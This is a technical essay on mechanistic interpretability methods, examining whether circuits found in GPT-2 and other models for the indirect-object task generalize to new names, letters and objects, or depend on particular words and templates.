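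A model may have seen a word in pretraining even if the word is absent from fine-tuning, though researchers have sometimes treated such words as new to the model. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) demonstrated the problem using COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, a word such as "hedgehog" occurs just once, as part of the subject. The test then uses it as part of the object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". A model trained only on COGS has to treat the word as an object without ever having seen it used as one. But Kim and colleagues tested T5, a Google model pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, which had almost certainly seen "hedgehog" used as an object many times.

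They compared this to a flawed version of the wug test, an experiment in which children give the plural of an invented word. If the experimenter asked about a slug instead of a wug, a child could answer "slugs" from memory, so the answer would not be evidence that the child knew a rule for plurals.

To remove the advantage of pretraining, Kim and colleagues replaced the controlled words throughout COGS with letter strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not appear in T5's pretraining text. They then fine-tuned T5 on the new version. It scored 64% to 69% on the generalization test, compared with 83% with the original words. Accuracy was far lower when they used new tokens with untrained vectors.

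However, this drop reflects T5's difficulty with the letter strings themselves as well as any reliance on seeing words in particular roles. Kim and colleagues also tested new sentences in which the controlled words kept their training role. Accuracy on these fell from 97% with real words to between 70% and 78% with letter strings. On the comparable test with changed roles, it fell from 96% to between 74% and 80%. The strings were therefore about as hard for T5 in a familiar role as in a new one. Tests of circuits need the same control, because failure on a new filler could come from difficulty in representing the word rather than from the rule.

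*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and confirmed its main result. Replacing the words caused a drastic drop in performance for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining. "Hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally new to a model that starts from random weights, so the contrast suggests that pretrained models benefit from what they learned about real words in pretraining.

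In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found a similar gradient in CLIP models, which match images to captions. Accuracy was highest for object-property pairings seen in training, lower for partly unseen pairings and lowest for fully unseen ones. For existing benchmarks, they estimated which pairings were familiar by checking for overlap with COCO, a public image collection. An analyst who can't search a language model's training data has to make a similar estimate, and may count a familiar filler as new.

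### Why a fitted mapping needs new names

Some researchers begin with an algorithm instead of a circuit and look for its variables inside the model. For IOI, the variable might be whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. The researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation vector into new coordinates, and reserve some of those coordinates for the variable. They then take the reserved coordinates from a run on one prompt, insert them into a run on another, and use φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into an activation. If the algorithm is right, the model's answer should change as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

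Training can put the algorithm into the map even if it is absent from the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input and that a suitable activation can produce any output. The proof shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

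Their experiments on IOI show that training can find maps of this kind in practice. They used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. Yet flexible non-linear maps reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy in randomly initialized networks of every size. These networks could not do the task, so the maps must have contributed the ability. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

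Sutter and colleagues kept the training and test sentences separate in these experiments, but the same names could occur in both. They then repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names in the two sets. For the untrained network, even a complex map no longer worked. For the trained network, non-linear maps still reached perfect accuracy, and linear maps reasonably high accuracy. In their main discussion, Sutter and colleagues say only that the learned map fails to generalize to new names, but in their detailed results, this is true only of the untrained network.

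This is probably because the map for the untrained network was itself a lookup over seen fillers. It had to learn which changes to the activations would make a random network favor "Juana" over "Kristi", and what it learned about those names didn't apply to others. In the trained network, the later layers can already turn information about position into a name. The map only has to find that information, which can take the same form for new names.

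This is good evidence that testing on new names can expose a map that performs the computation attributed to the model, but it comes from one model size and one layer. The map could also have failed on the untrained network because it was poorly trained. In an earlier check with shared names, Sutter and colleagues could not find a good map for one of five versions of the model, even though that version had learned the task, and they suspected they had not trained the map well enough.

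Testing on new names does not catch every error of this kind. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) trained a single direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small to carry the order of the two names. Patching along this direction between prompts with opposite orders reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average. But patching the whole layer increased the difference by 8%, so the layer did not normally help convey the order.

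A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. It turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0, though it would affect the output if it changed. If we run the network on 3 and patch from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden vector changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output from 3 to 5. The patch uses variation in the irrelevant first unit to activate the dormant second one, while the third unit, which normally carries the answer, stays at 3.

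The direction in GPT-2's MLP worked much the same way. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect of the patch fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Held-out names might not reveal this illusion, because the ignored part could track the order of any two names. Patching the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a more direct check. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the removal test, since removing the corresponding part reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

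### Counting names instead of prompts

A test with 1,000 prompts but only 20 names is more like a test with 20 subjects who each answer 50 questions than one with 1,000 subjects. A circuit that handles "Zelda" badly will probably do so in many sentences, so another prompt about Zelda adds less information than a prompt with a new name.

For an average score, the standard correction for grouped data gives an effective sample size of

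n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number of prompts per name, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same name. With 1,000 prompts, 50 per name and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 / 10.8, or about 93 independent prompts. If accuracy is 90%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 6 percentage points, not the 2 points that 1,000 independent prompts would give.

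Adding more prompts about the same names hardly helps. Doubling the number of prompts to 2,000 raises the effective sample size only to 96, and its upper limit is 20 / 0.2 = 100. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 40 names raises the effective sample size to 172. The correlation of 0.2 is only an example, and an analyst should estimate it from the results. The formula is best used as a guide for planning, because it assigns each prompt to one name, while an IOI prompt contains two.

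uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, faced a related problem. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupt ones to make a million pairs, but each prompt took part in 1,000 of them. When calculating how precisely they had estimated a circuit's worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore counted the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which they describe as conservative. That number is reasonable for claims about prompts drawn from the same lists, but not for claims about new words. Their IOI prompts used only eight different objects, so for the question of how the circuit handles objects in general, the sample size is eight.

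A different calculation applies when the question is how many names the circuit fails on. Suppose the analyst has defined failure in advance, for instance as choosing the wrong person in more than 5% of a name's prompts, and none of the 20 test names fails. If a proportion p of all names would fail, the chance of drawing 20 that pass is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

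A perfect result is therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on about 14% of names. A single failure among the 20 would raise the limit to about 22%. The limit depends mainly on the number of names:

| Held-out names, none of which fails | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* used 40 new names, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with failure on 7% of names. These limits assume that the test names are a random sample of the names the claim is about. Success on twenty common English names therefore can't support a claim about rare names or names from other languages.

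### What success leaves open

A model could still be looking names up even if the circuit passes on hundreds of test names without a failure. If the model has learned a separate entry for each of 5,000 common first names, and the analyst draws both the discovery names and the test names from those 5,000, then every test name has an entry, and a circuit that contains the whole table will pass. To rule out such a table, the analyst needs names that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

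Success on new names is also consistent with a category-general mechanism. A circuit might mark first names using features they all share, then move only marked words to the output. It would need no entry for any particular name, so it would work on new names, but it could fail on letters or cities. One comparison by Rai and colleagues gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. A circuit found on names had a faithfulness of 0.94 on names but only 0.62 on single letters, and one found on letters scored 0.90 on letters and 0.65 on names.

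## Whether the words in a template are interchangeable

A circuit can fail on particular words, even words from the list that researchers used to find it. According to the role-general view, this should not happen, because any word that can fill a slot should work as well as any other. This prediction is especially strong for the objects and places in IOI prompts. The three-step rule uses only the names, so replacing "drink" with "necklace" should leave the answer unchanged.

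### Searching for a circuit's worst prompts

Average scores can hide a few words that a circuit handles badly, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from the full model. They tested published circuits for three tasks, including IOI and the year comparison, on a million pairs of clean and corrupt prompts per task. For each pair, they ran the circuit with resample ablation and compared its output with the model's using the KL divergence,

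D(M ‖ C) = Σ M(t) log(M(t) / C(t)),

where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.7%.

In the main experiment, any clean prompt could go with any corrupt one, so a prompt about a necklace might receive activations from a prompt about a drink. A second experiment matched the pairs, so that IOI prompts shared an object and a place, and year prompts shared a noun and a century:

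| Task | Pairs | Mean divergence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Year comparison | Mixed | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Year comparison | Matched | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Mixing objects and places could raise the divergence even if the model doesn't use them to choose between the names. The argument for mixing is that the IOI rule doesn't use the object or the place, so changing them shouldn't raise the divergence. But the divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and the model could use the object to decide whether a name or a word such as "the" comes next.

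The mixed figures are also hard to reconcile with the outputs published with them. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's most likely next token was the right name, yet the divergence was above 13. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the top token can contribute at most about 10.8 to the divergence. The matched figures are therefore safer to rely on.

Because a maximum depends on which pairs happen to be in the sample, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derived a bound for high percentiles. To find a value that at least 95% of all pairs' divergences stay below, an analyst draws pairs at random and takes the 96th percentile of their divergences, which leaves a margin of one percentage point. This value is too low only if at least 96% of the draws came from the lowest 95% of the distribution. With 1,282 independent pairs, the binomial probability of this is 5%.

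A bound on the 95th percentile can miss a word on which the circuit fails. If each prompt uses two names from a list of 100, each name occurs in only 2% of prompts, so the circuit could fail on every prompt that contains "Zelda" and still have a low 95th percentile. If it failed on every prompt that contains one particular object out of eight, the 95th percentile would rise, because each object occurs in 12.5% of prompts.

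### Kisses, necklaces and round years

The object in the ten worst mixed IOI pairs was always a kiss, a necklace or a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. When they grouped all the pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly in the highest percentiles, but some other objects did poorly too. The top ten are weaker evidence than they seem, because they contain only six different clean prompts. All four "kiss" pairs use the same clean prompt, about Erica and Justin, and three of the six prompts are about a basketball.

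The kind of error depended on the corrupt prompts. In eight of the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit's first choice was "them", while in all ten of the worst matched pairs it was the repeated name. For instance, when Jacob gave a necklace, the full model chose "Stephen" and the circuit chose "Jacob". Rachel was the giver in four of these ten matched prompts, so the circuit might handle some names worse than others, but ten prompts are too few to establish that. The full model, GPT-2, chose the right name in all 20 cases, so the circuit fails to explain the model's behavior on these prompts.

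For the year comparison, the worst mixed pairs combined a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupt year ending in 01. This combination is the hardest because few end years are valid after 1694 and almost all are valid after 1601. The worst matched pairs depended more on the specific filler, with a start year ending in 20 or 80 in all ten. After 1520, the model's top end years were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, so Hanna and colleagues' score, which only measures whether the end year is later, would not detect the difference. The model's tendency toward round numbers seems to depend partly on components outside the circuit.

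### The trouble with "the keys"

The full model fails more often on prompts that contain certain words. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with 29 first names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence frames. The model got 79.7% right. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%. The rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five random samples of prompts.

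To look for a cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Of its 24,576 features, the one that best distinguished failures from successes had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys. On average, it was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. But removing it from the residual stream did not restore accuracy on the "keys" prompts. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. In the other four samples, a different feature best distinguished failures from successes.

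The correlation may reflect little more than the presence of the word. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt, and in a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", those tokens include "keys". Any feature that responds to this word will then correlate with failure, even if it doesn't help cause the failure. They note that the cause could involve several features together or lie in an earlier layer.

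It is also unclear whether the model confused the two people. The scoring counted any first generated word other than the right name as a failure, so the model could fail without choosing the wrong person, for example by continuing "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car". This continuation is more likely after "keys" than after "flowers". The article before the object can't be the whole explanation, because the model did far better with "the ball", "the gift", "the bag" and "the flowers".

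GPT-2 often gives substantial probability to other words even on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the right name had an average probability of only 49%, although it almost always outranked the wrong one. Comparing the two names' logits would show which kind of failure "the keys" produces. Here are two hypothetical results for a prompt in which Mary is the right answer:

| | "the" | "Mary" | "John" | "Mary" minus "John" |
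|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another phrase begins | 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| The model prefers the wrong person | 15 | 13 | 14 | −1 |

The audit counts both as failures because "the" is the top prediction. In the first case, the model distinguishes the two people about as well as it does on ordinary prompts, and the object has only made a name less likely to come next. Only the second case would be evidence against the three-step rule. The same comparison would make the ablation more informative, because removing a feature could improve the choice between the names without making either one the top prediction.

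### An object can change which name wins

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared only the two names. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong one higher on 884 of their 100,000 prompts. Errors are so rare that a circuit can fail to reproduce most of them and still look faithful. With mean ablation, the original IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. It reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors and gave the right answer on the rest, so it can't explain why the model got those wrong.

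To find out what the circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would make it repeat the model's mistakes. They added 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so its larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

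Zhang and colleagues tested the object's influence on 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced and the original circuit did not. They ran the larger circuit on the original prompt, but replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the swap while holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the choice between the two people, partly through the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

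The names also mattered. Five heads in the first layer changed the representation of the right name that the later name movers received, and making only this change in the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These experiments are direct evidence that the words in the slots are not fully interchangeable. However, they explain few prompts, because 137 errors are only about 0.5% of the test set. Zhang and colleagues also chose the added heads for their ability to reproduce errors. Moreover, a word that occasionally changes which of two names the model picks is different from a lookup table that supplies the answer. The results fit a mechanism that mostly follows roles, though particular words can interfere with it.

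### Separating the word from the sentence frame

A filler effect is a difference between words in the same sentence frame, and a template effect is a difference between frames that contain the same words. In the "keys" audit, accuracy in each of the four frames was within 4 percentage points of the overall figure, while the failure rates for different objects were more than 90 points apart, so the problem was a filler effect.

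Template effects can be large in other tasks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and measured how many edges the circuits shared. In GPT-2 small, the templates for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. A circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" favored the wrong verb form when Wu and colleagues used it on "The teachers the parent". They also found template differences in IOI and the year comparison, and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

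Some of these differences have other explanations. The "templates" for the year comparison use the same sentence and differ in the tens digit of the start year, so they test different fillers rather than different wording. From the second decade of the century onward, the circuits changed gradually from one decade to the next, which fits the features for ranges of years in MLP 10. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, did not reach the faithfulness that Wu and colleagues required in the other tasks, so differences between those circuits may partly reflect what each one lacks.

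Wu and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with worst-case faithfulness scores. When the model's own effect on a prompt is close to zero, dividing by it can turn a small discrepancy into an enormous error. This problem doesn't affect the worst cases described above, because they use KL divergence, which doesn't involve this division.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for IOI prompts with 15 different wordings. Half the prompts had the receiver's name first, and half had the giver's name first. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided cleanly by name order and showed no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording.

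One of GPT-2's name movers got different signals depending on whether the receiver came first or second. When the receiver came second, several earlier heads marked that name with a feature that an automated labeling method described as the second item in a parallel pair. When the receiver came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about structure. The labels are only suggestive, but "the second item in a pair" is a role, so this template effect is not evidence for lookup over seen fillers.

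Two samples from the same template produce somewhat different circuits, so any comparison between templates needs that variation as a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this baseline for models that rate text. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did. When the labels of the prompt's fields were renamed as well, the overlap fell by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits found on paraphrased prompts, and these results were more stable than those from resampled data. Near-zero overlap between templates is therefore not the general rule.

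An analyst could separate the two effects for IOI by putting every object in every frame and recording the difference between the two names' logits for each combination. If an object does badly in every frame, that suggests the word is the cause, whereas the template is the more likely cause if all objects do badly in it. "Keys" might do badly only when it comes directly before "to". In one of the standard IOI frames, the two people get the object at a place, and then one of them decides "to give it to" the other. If GPT-2 does well with "keys" in that frame but not after "gave the keys to", the likely cause is the phrase "keys to the", and the circuit that chooses between the names may be working normally in both cases.

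## Generalizing across a word category versus computing over roles

Success on new first names can't distinguish a role-general algorithm from a category-general mechanism, because the two differ only when other kinds of words fill the slots. To see how they differ, suppose a name mover gives each word in the prompt the score

s = a·n − b·d,

where n is 1 for a name and 0 for any other word, and d is 1 for a word that occurs twice and 0 otherwise. The head copies the word with the highest score. In the usual IOI prompt, "Mary" scores a, "John" scores a − b and "store" scores 0. Being a name puts "Mary" ahead of "store", but it can't decide between "Mary" and "John". That choice depends on b, which reflects the role "word that occurs only once". The mechanism does compute over a role, but only within a category.

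If letters replace the names, the unrepeated letter scores 0 and the repeated one scores −b. The gap between them is still b, but the correct letter now ties with "store". An analyst who compares only the two letters would miss the tie. If the model also detects repetition only for names, as one of the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit may do, both letters score 0 and the gap disappears.

### How a new word can join a category

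A category-general mechanism handles a new name only if the model treats the word as a name. Kim and Smolensky, in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (2021), studied this step in BERT-large, a Google model that fills in missing words. They took two tokens that BERT's training had never used and fine-tuned the model on one sentence for each, such as "A blick needs two people" for a noun and "She dax at the group" for a verb. Fine-tuning changed only the embeddings of these two tokens.

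BERT then had to prefer "blick" in new sentences that called for a noun and "dax" in those that called for a verb. It did so 88.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for the other pairs of categories ranged from 67.3% for nouns and adverbs to 87.3% for verbs and adjectives. Learning was slow, taking an average of 51 passes over the two sentences.

Because the rest of BERT stayed fixed, a new word could behave like a noun just by acquiring a suitable vector. A new name could succeed on IOI in the same way. Kim and Smolensky describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for abstraction, since a new word might imitate one familiar noun with a nearby vector. Models may also learn about categories early, since Jian and Manning (2026) report in *Humans and transformer LMs* that as GPT-2 small learns a construction, behavior common to a whole class of words appears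 before behavior specific to individual words.

Generalizing across a word category can also look like computing over roles. Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022) adapted the method in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* to teach BERT-type models "thax" as a thing given and "ricket" as a recipient. After training on active sentences such as "I gave the teacher a thax", BERT placed the words correctly at least 95% of the time, including in passive sentences and sentences of the form "gave the ... to the ...".

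But recipients are usually animate, so the model may have learned only that a ricket is a living thing. Results with other verbs fit this explanation. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, learned the new words with "give" and then had to place them in sentences of the form "told the ... to the ...". It chose correctly for at least 92.5% of recipients but only 15% to 45% of the things told. Petty and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by giving each new word a vector that suits the verb's usual nouns. Animacy can't explain success on IOI, because both candidates are people.

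### Prompts that separate the three views

A series of tests can move step by step away from ordinary names:

1. **New names:** "When Zelda and Omar went to the store, Omar gave a drink to" (answer: "Zelda").
2. **Letters:** "When Person P and Person Q went to the store, Person Q gave a drink to Person" (answer: "P").
3. **Objects:** "When the lamp and the hammer went to the store, the hammer gave a drink to the" (answer: "lamp").
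4. **Mixed categories:** "When Mary and Q went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "Q"), along with the version in which Q is the giver.
5. **Same filler, new role:** "When Zelda and Omar went to the store, Zelda gave a drink to" (answer: "Omar"), after a search in which "Zelda" was only ever the receiver.

The three views make different predictions:

| Test | Role-general | Category-general | Lookup over seen names |
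|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Correct | Correct | No basis for choosing |
| Letters or objects | Correct | Right word doesn't stand out | No basis for choosing |
| Mixed, name is the answer | Correct | Correct | Correct if the name has an entry |
| Mixed, letter is the answer | Correct | Leans toward the name | Leans toward the name |
| Same filler, new role | Correct | Correct | Fails if entries are specific to a role |

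The new names must be new to the model, not just to the analyst. Letters are common tokens, so a model could have lookup entries for them too. Success on letters is good evidence against a mechanism limited to names, but not against a larger lookup that includes letters.

Mixed prompts make it possible to measure the effects of category and role separately. In the toy mechanism, the right answer leads by a + b when it is the name and by b − a when it is the letter. If the two leads are 5 and −1, half their sum gives b = 2, the effect of the role, and half their difference gives a = 3, the preference for names. That preference isn't a flaw in itself, because a name is much more likely than a lone letter to follow "gave a drink to" in ordinary text. A smaller b when letters or objects fill both slots would be more revealing, because the role would then have less influence on the answer.

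### Names and letters in three models

Rai and colleagues ran a version of the letter test as part of their work on data-driven circuit discovery. Their seven IOI datasets varied the order of the names, the voice of the verb, the number of people, whether there was an extra sentence, and whether the people were identified by names or letters. For each dataset, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and held out 200 prompts for testing.

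Their main search method was EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Patching each edge in turn would take one run of the model per edge. EAP-IG instead estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, at several points between the corrupt and clean activations. The faithfulness scores were:

| Model | Test prompts | Circuit found on names | Circuit found on letters |
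|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 small | Letters | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Names | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Letters | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Names | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Letters | 0.78 | 0.92 |

In every row, the circuit from the other category did worse than the dedicated circuit, by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. It still recovered 67% to 90% as much of the model's performance. The name and letter circuits shared 30% to 39% of their combined edges, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same dataset and 2.6% for random sets of edges.

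The full GPT-2 small model got 99.8% of the letter prompts right, and the other two full models got all of them right. So these results are not evidence that the models can do the task only with names. They also don't show whether each model has a separate mechanism for each category, or one rule with different edges for bringing names and letters in and out.

Part of the gap in GPT-2 may also come from the search for the circuit. The circuit found with discovery prompts that always put the receiver's name first scored only 0.43 on letters. The one found with prompts that always put the giver's name first scored 0.77, close to the dedicated letter circuit's 0.83. Both sets of prompts contained only names, so the word category can't explain the 0.34 difference between the scores, which is larger than the apparent 0.27 gap between names and letters. Rai and colleagues' noise estimate covers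 the choice of test prompts but not of discovery prompts.

The letter prompts also change more than the fillers. They end in "Person" instead of "to", and "Person" comes before every letter. An induction head can match the final "Person" to the earlier ones and attend to the letters that followed them, which it can't do in the prompts with names. This could explain some of the edges that only the letter circuit has.

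In Llama, adding a third name hurt performance more than replacing names with letters. The circuit for two people scored 0.57 on prompts with three people, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found on those prompts.

Changing the prompts from active to passive voice had almost no effect. In the passive prompts, John "was given a drink by" Mary, so Mary becomes the giver instead of the receiver, but her name still occurs only once. (Rai and colleagues say this change preserves who gives and who receives, but their example reverses the roles.) In all three models, the circuit for each voice scored no more than 0.04 below the dedicated circuit when tested on the other voice's prompts. This result is expected if the circuits track which name is repeated rather than who receives the drink.

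### Low scores from a weaker method

Rai and colleagues also used plain EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from a single gradient. In GPT-2, the circuit that EAP found using names scored 0.07 on names and 0.29 on letters. The circuit failed to explain the names it was found on, so its higher score on letters should not be taken as a sign that it generalizes to them.

Six of the seven EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 scored below 0.3 on their own data, and the worst scored −0.85. Rai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about mechanism from such circuits. All 69 comparable EAP-IG scores, across tasks and models, were above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. Patching edges directly in GPT-2 also produced a clear gap between names and letters, so the gap doesn't depend on the gradient approximation.

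### Grouping the prompts before the search

An analyst who searches on names and letters together to find a role-general circuit could instead get one circuit that combines two mechanisms, as happened with addition and box puzzles.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first. Their method estimates how much each edge matters for each prompt and keeps the most important edges until they account for 99% of the total effect. It then clusters prompts that rely on similar edges and runs the usual search separately on each cluster. When set to form two clusters from a mixture of name and letter prompts, the method separated the two kinds perfectly in all three models, without access to the labels.

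This changes the conclusion from "the IOI circuit generalizes poorly to letters" to "the model relies on partly different edges for names and letters". But a separate cluster doesn't necessarily mean a separate mechanism. In Llama, most passive prompts also formed their own cluster, even though the active and passive circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts.

Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses. The two-cluster result depended on telling the method how many groups to form, because its automatic rule typically split two or three kinds of prompts into about ten groups. They examined the clusters' circuits for the seven pairs of datasets, drawn from IOI and the box puzzles, in which neither dataset's circuit worked well on the other's prompts. In four pairs, different clusters' circuits clearly covered different kinds of prompts, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern.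 Random groups produced such a separation in two of the seven pairs.

### Heads that copy colors as well as names

An earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), tested whether the same heads serve different tasks. It compared IOI with a task about colored objects in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) mattered for both. The shared heads included those that detect repeated words and those that copy the answer.

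The tasks differ in what directs the copying heads' attention. In IOI, S-inhibition heads direct it away from the repeated name. In the color task, three "content gatherer" heads direct it toward the right color, using the word "color" and the object in the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked this information, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colors would give.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, even without that interference. Its S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colors. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, along with a negative name mover, to attend only to the two wrong colors. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new errors. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colors, as the account of IOI predicts.

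These results are good evidence that the last steps of the IOI circuit aren't limited to names. But the researchers chose which colors to suppress, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can determine the role without that intervention. The color task also requires a different role, the color of a particular object, which the model has to find by other means. A shared head could still process the categories differently, reading names along some directions of the residual stream and colors along others. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between circuits is hard to quantify.

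*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) followed up on those directions by splitting the weight matrices of GPT-2 small's heads into simpler components. It found that each S-inhibition head affects a name mover mainly through one or two of these components. Scaling one of them up or down switched the name mover's attention between the first and second names. The inserted vector came from the weights rather than a prompt, so it contained no information about the names themselves. Patching these directions between IOI prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference but reversed the model's choice only 35% of the time, so they probably don't carry the whole signal.

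The same directions also work for objects. In Merullo and colleagues' Laundry List task, a prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a new order. As in IOI, the answer is the word that hasn't been repeated. Different settings of three components made the name mover attend to different places in the list. With three objects, choosing the setting for the correct place raised accuracy from 64% to 86%.

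The signal selects a place in the list for both names and objects, which is stronger evidence that it is role-like than shared heads alone would be. The signal was less precise in longer lists, where the settings for different places began to fragment at around ten objects.

### Retrieval by position and by word

Newer models also have trouble with long lists if they rely on position alone, and they compensate by using the words themselves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) separated these strategies in *Mixing Mechanisms* by patching between two prompts. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

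They inserted the activation at the end of the second prompt into the run on the original. The answer depends on what that activation carries:

- A positional signal points to the second pair, because Ann comes second in the second prompt. The answer becomes "jam".
- A lexical signal carries the word "Ann", which the model matches to Ann in the original prompt. The answer becomes "ale".
- A reflexive signal points directly to the word "pie", wherever it occurs. The answer becomes "pie".

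When the prompt contained 20 groups of words, position mostly controlled the answer for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, it explained only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so the positional signal was still present but blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture of strategies in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

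They then predicted Gemma's probabilities from a weighted sum of the three signals. The predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions that assumed the model always picks the exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely. A less strict positional account, in which the signal could spread to neighboring groups, scored between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other two signals.

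A model can use a word's identity without looking up a stored answer. To find what Ann loves, it can match "Ann" in the question to "Ann" in the list, and the same procedure would work for "Zelda". The reflexive signal also depends on the prompt. When a patch made the signal point to "cod", a word missing from the original prompt, the model did not answer "cod". The same patch did produce "cod" one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

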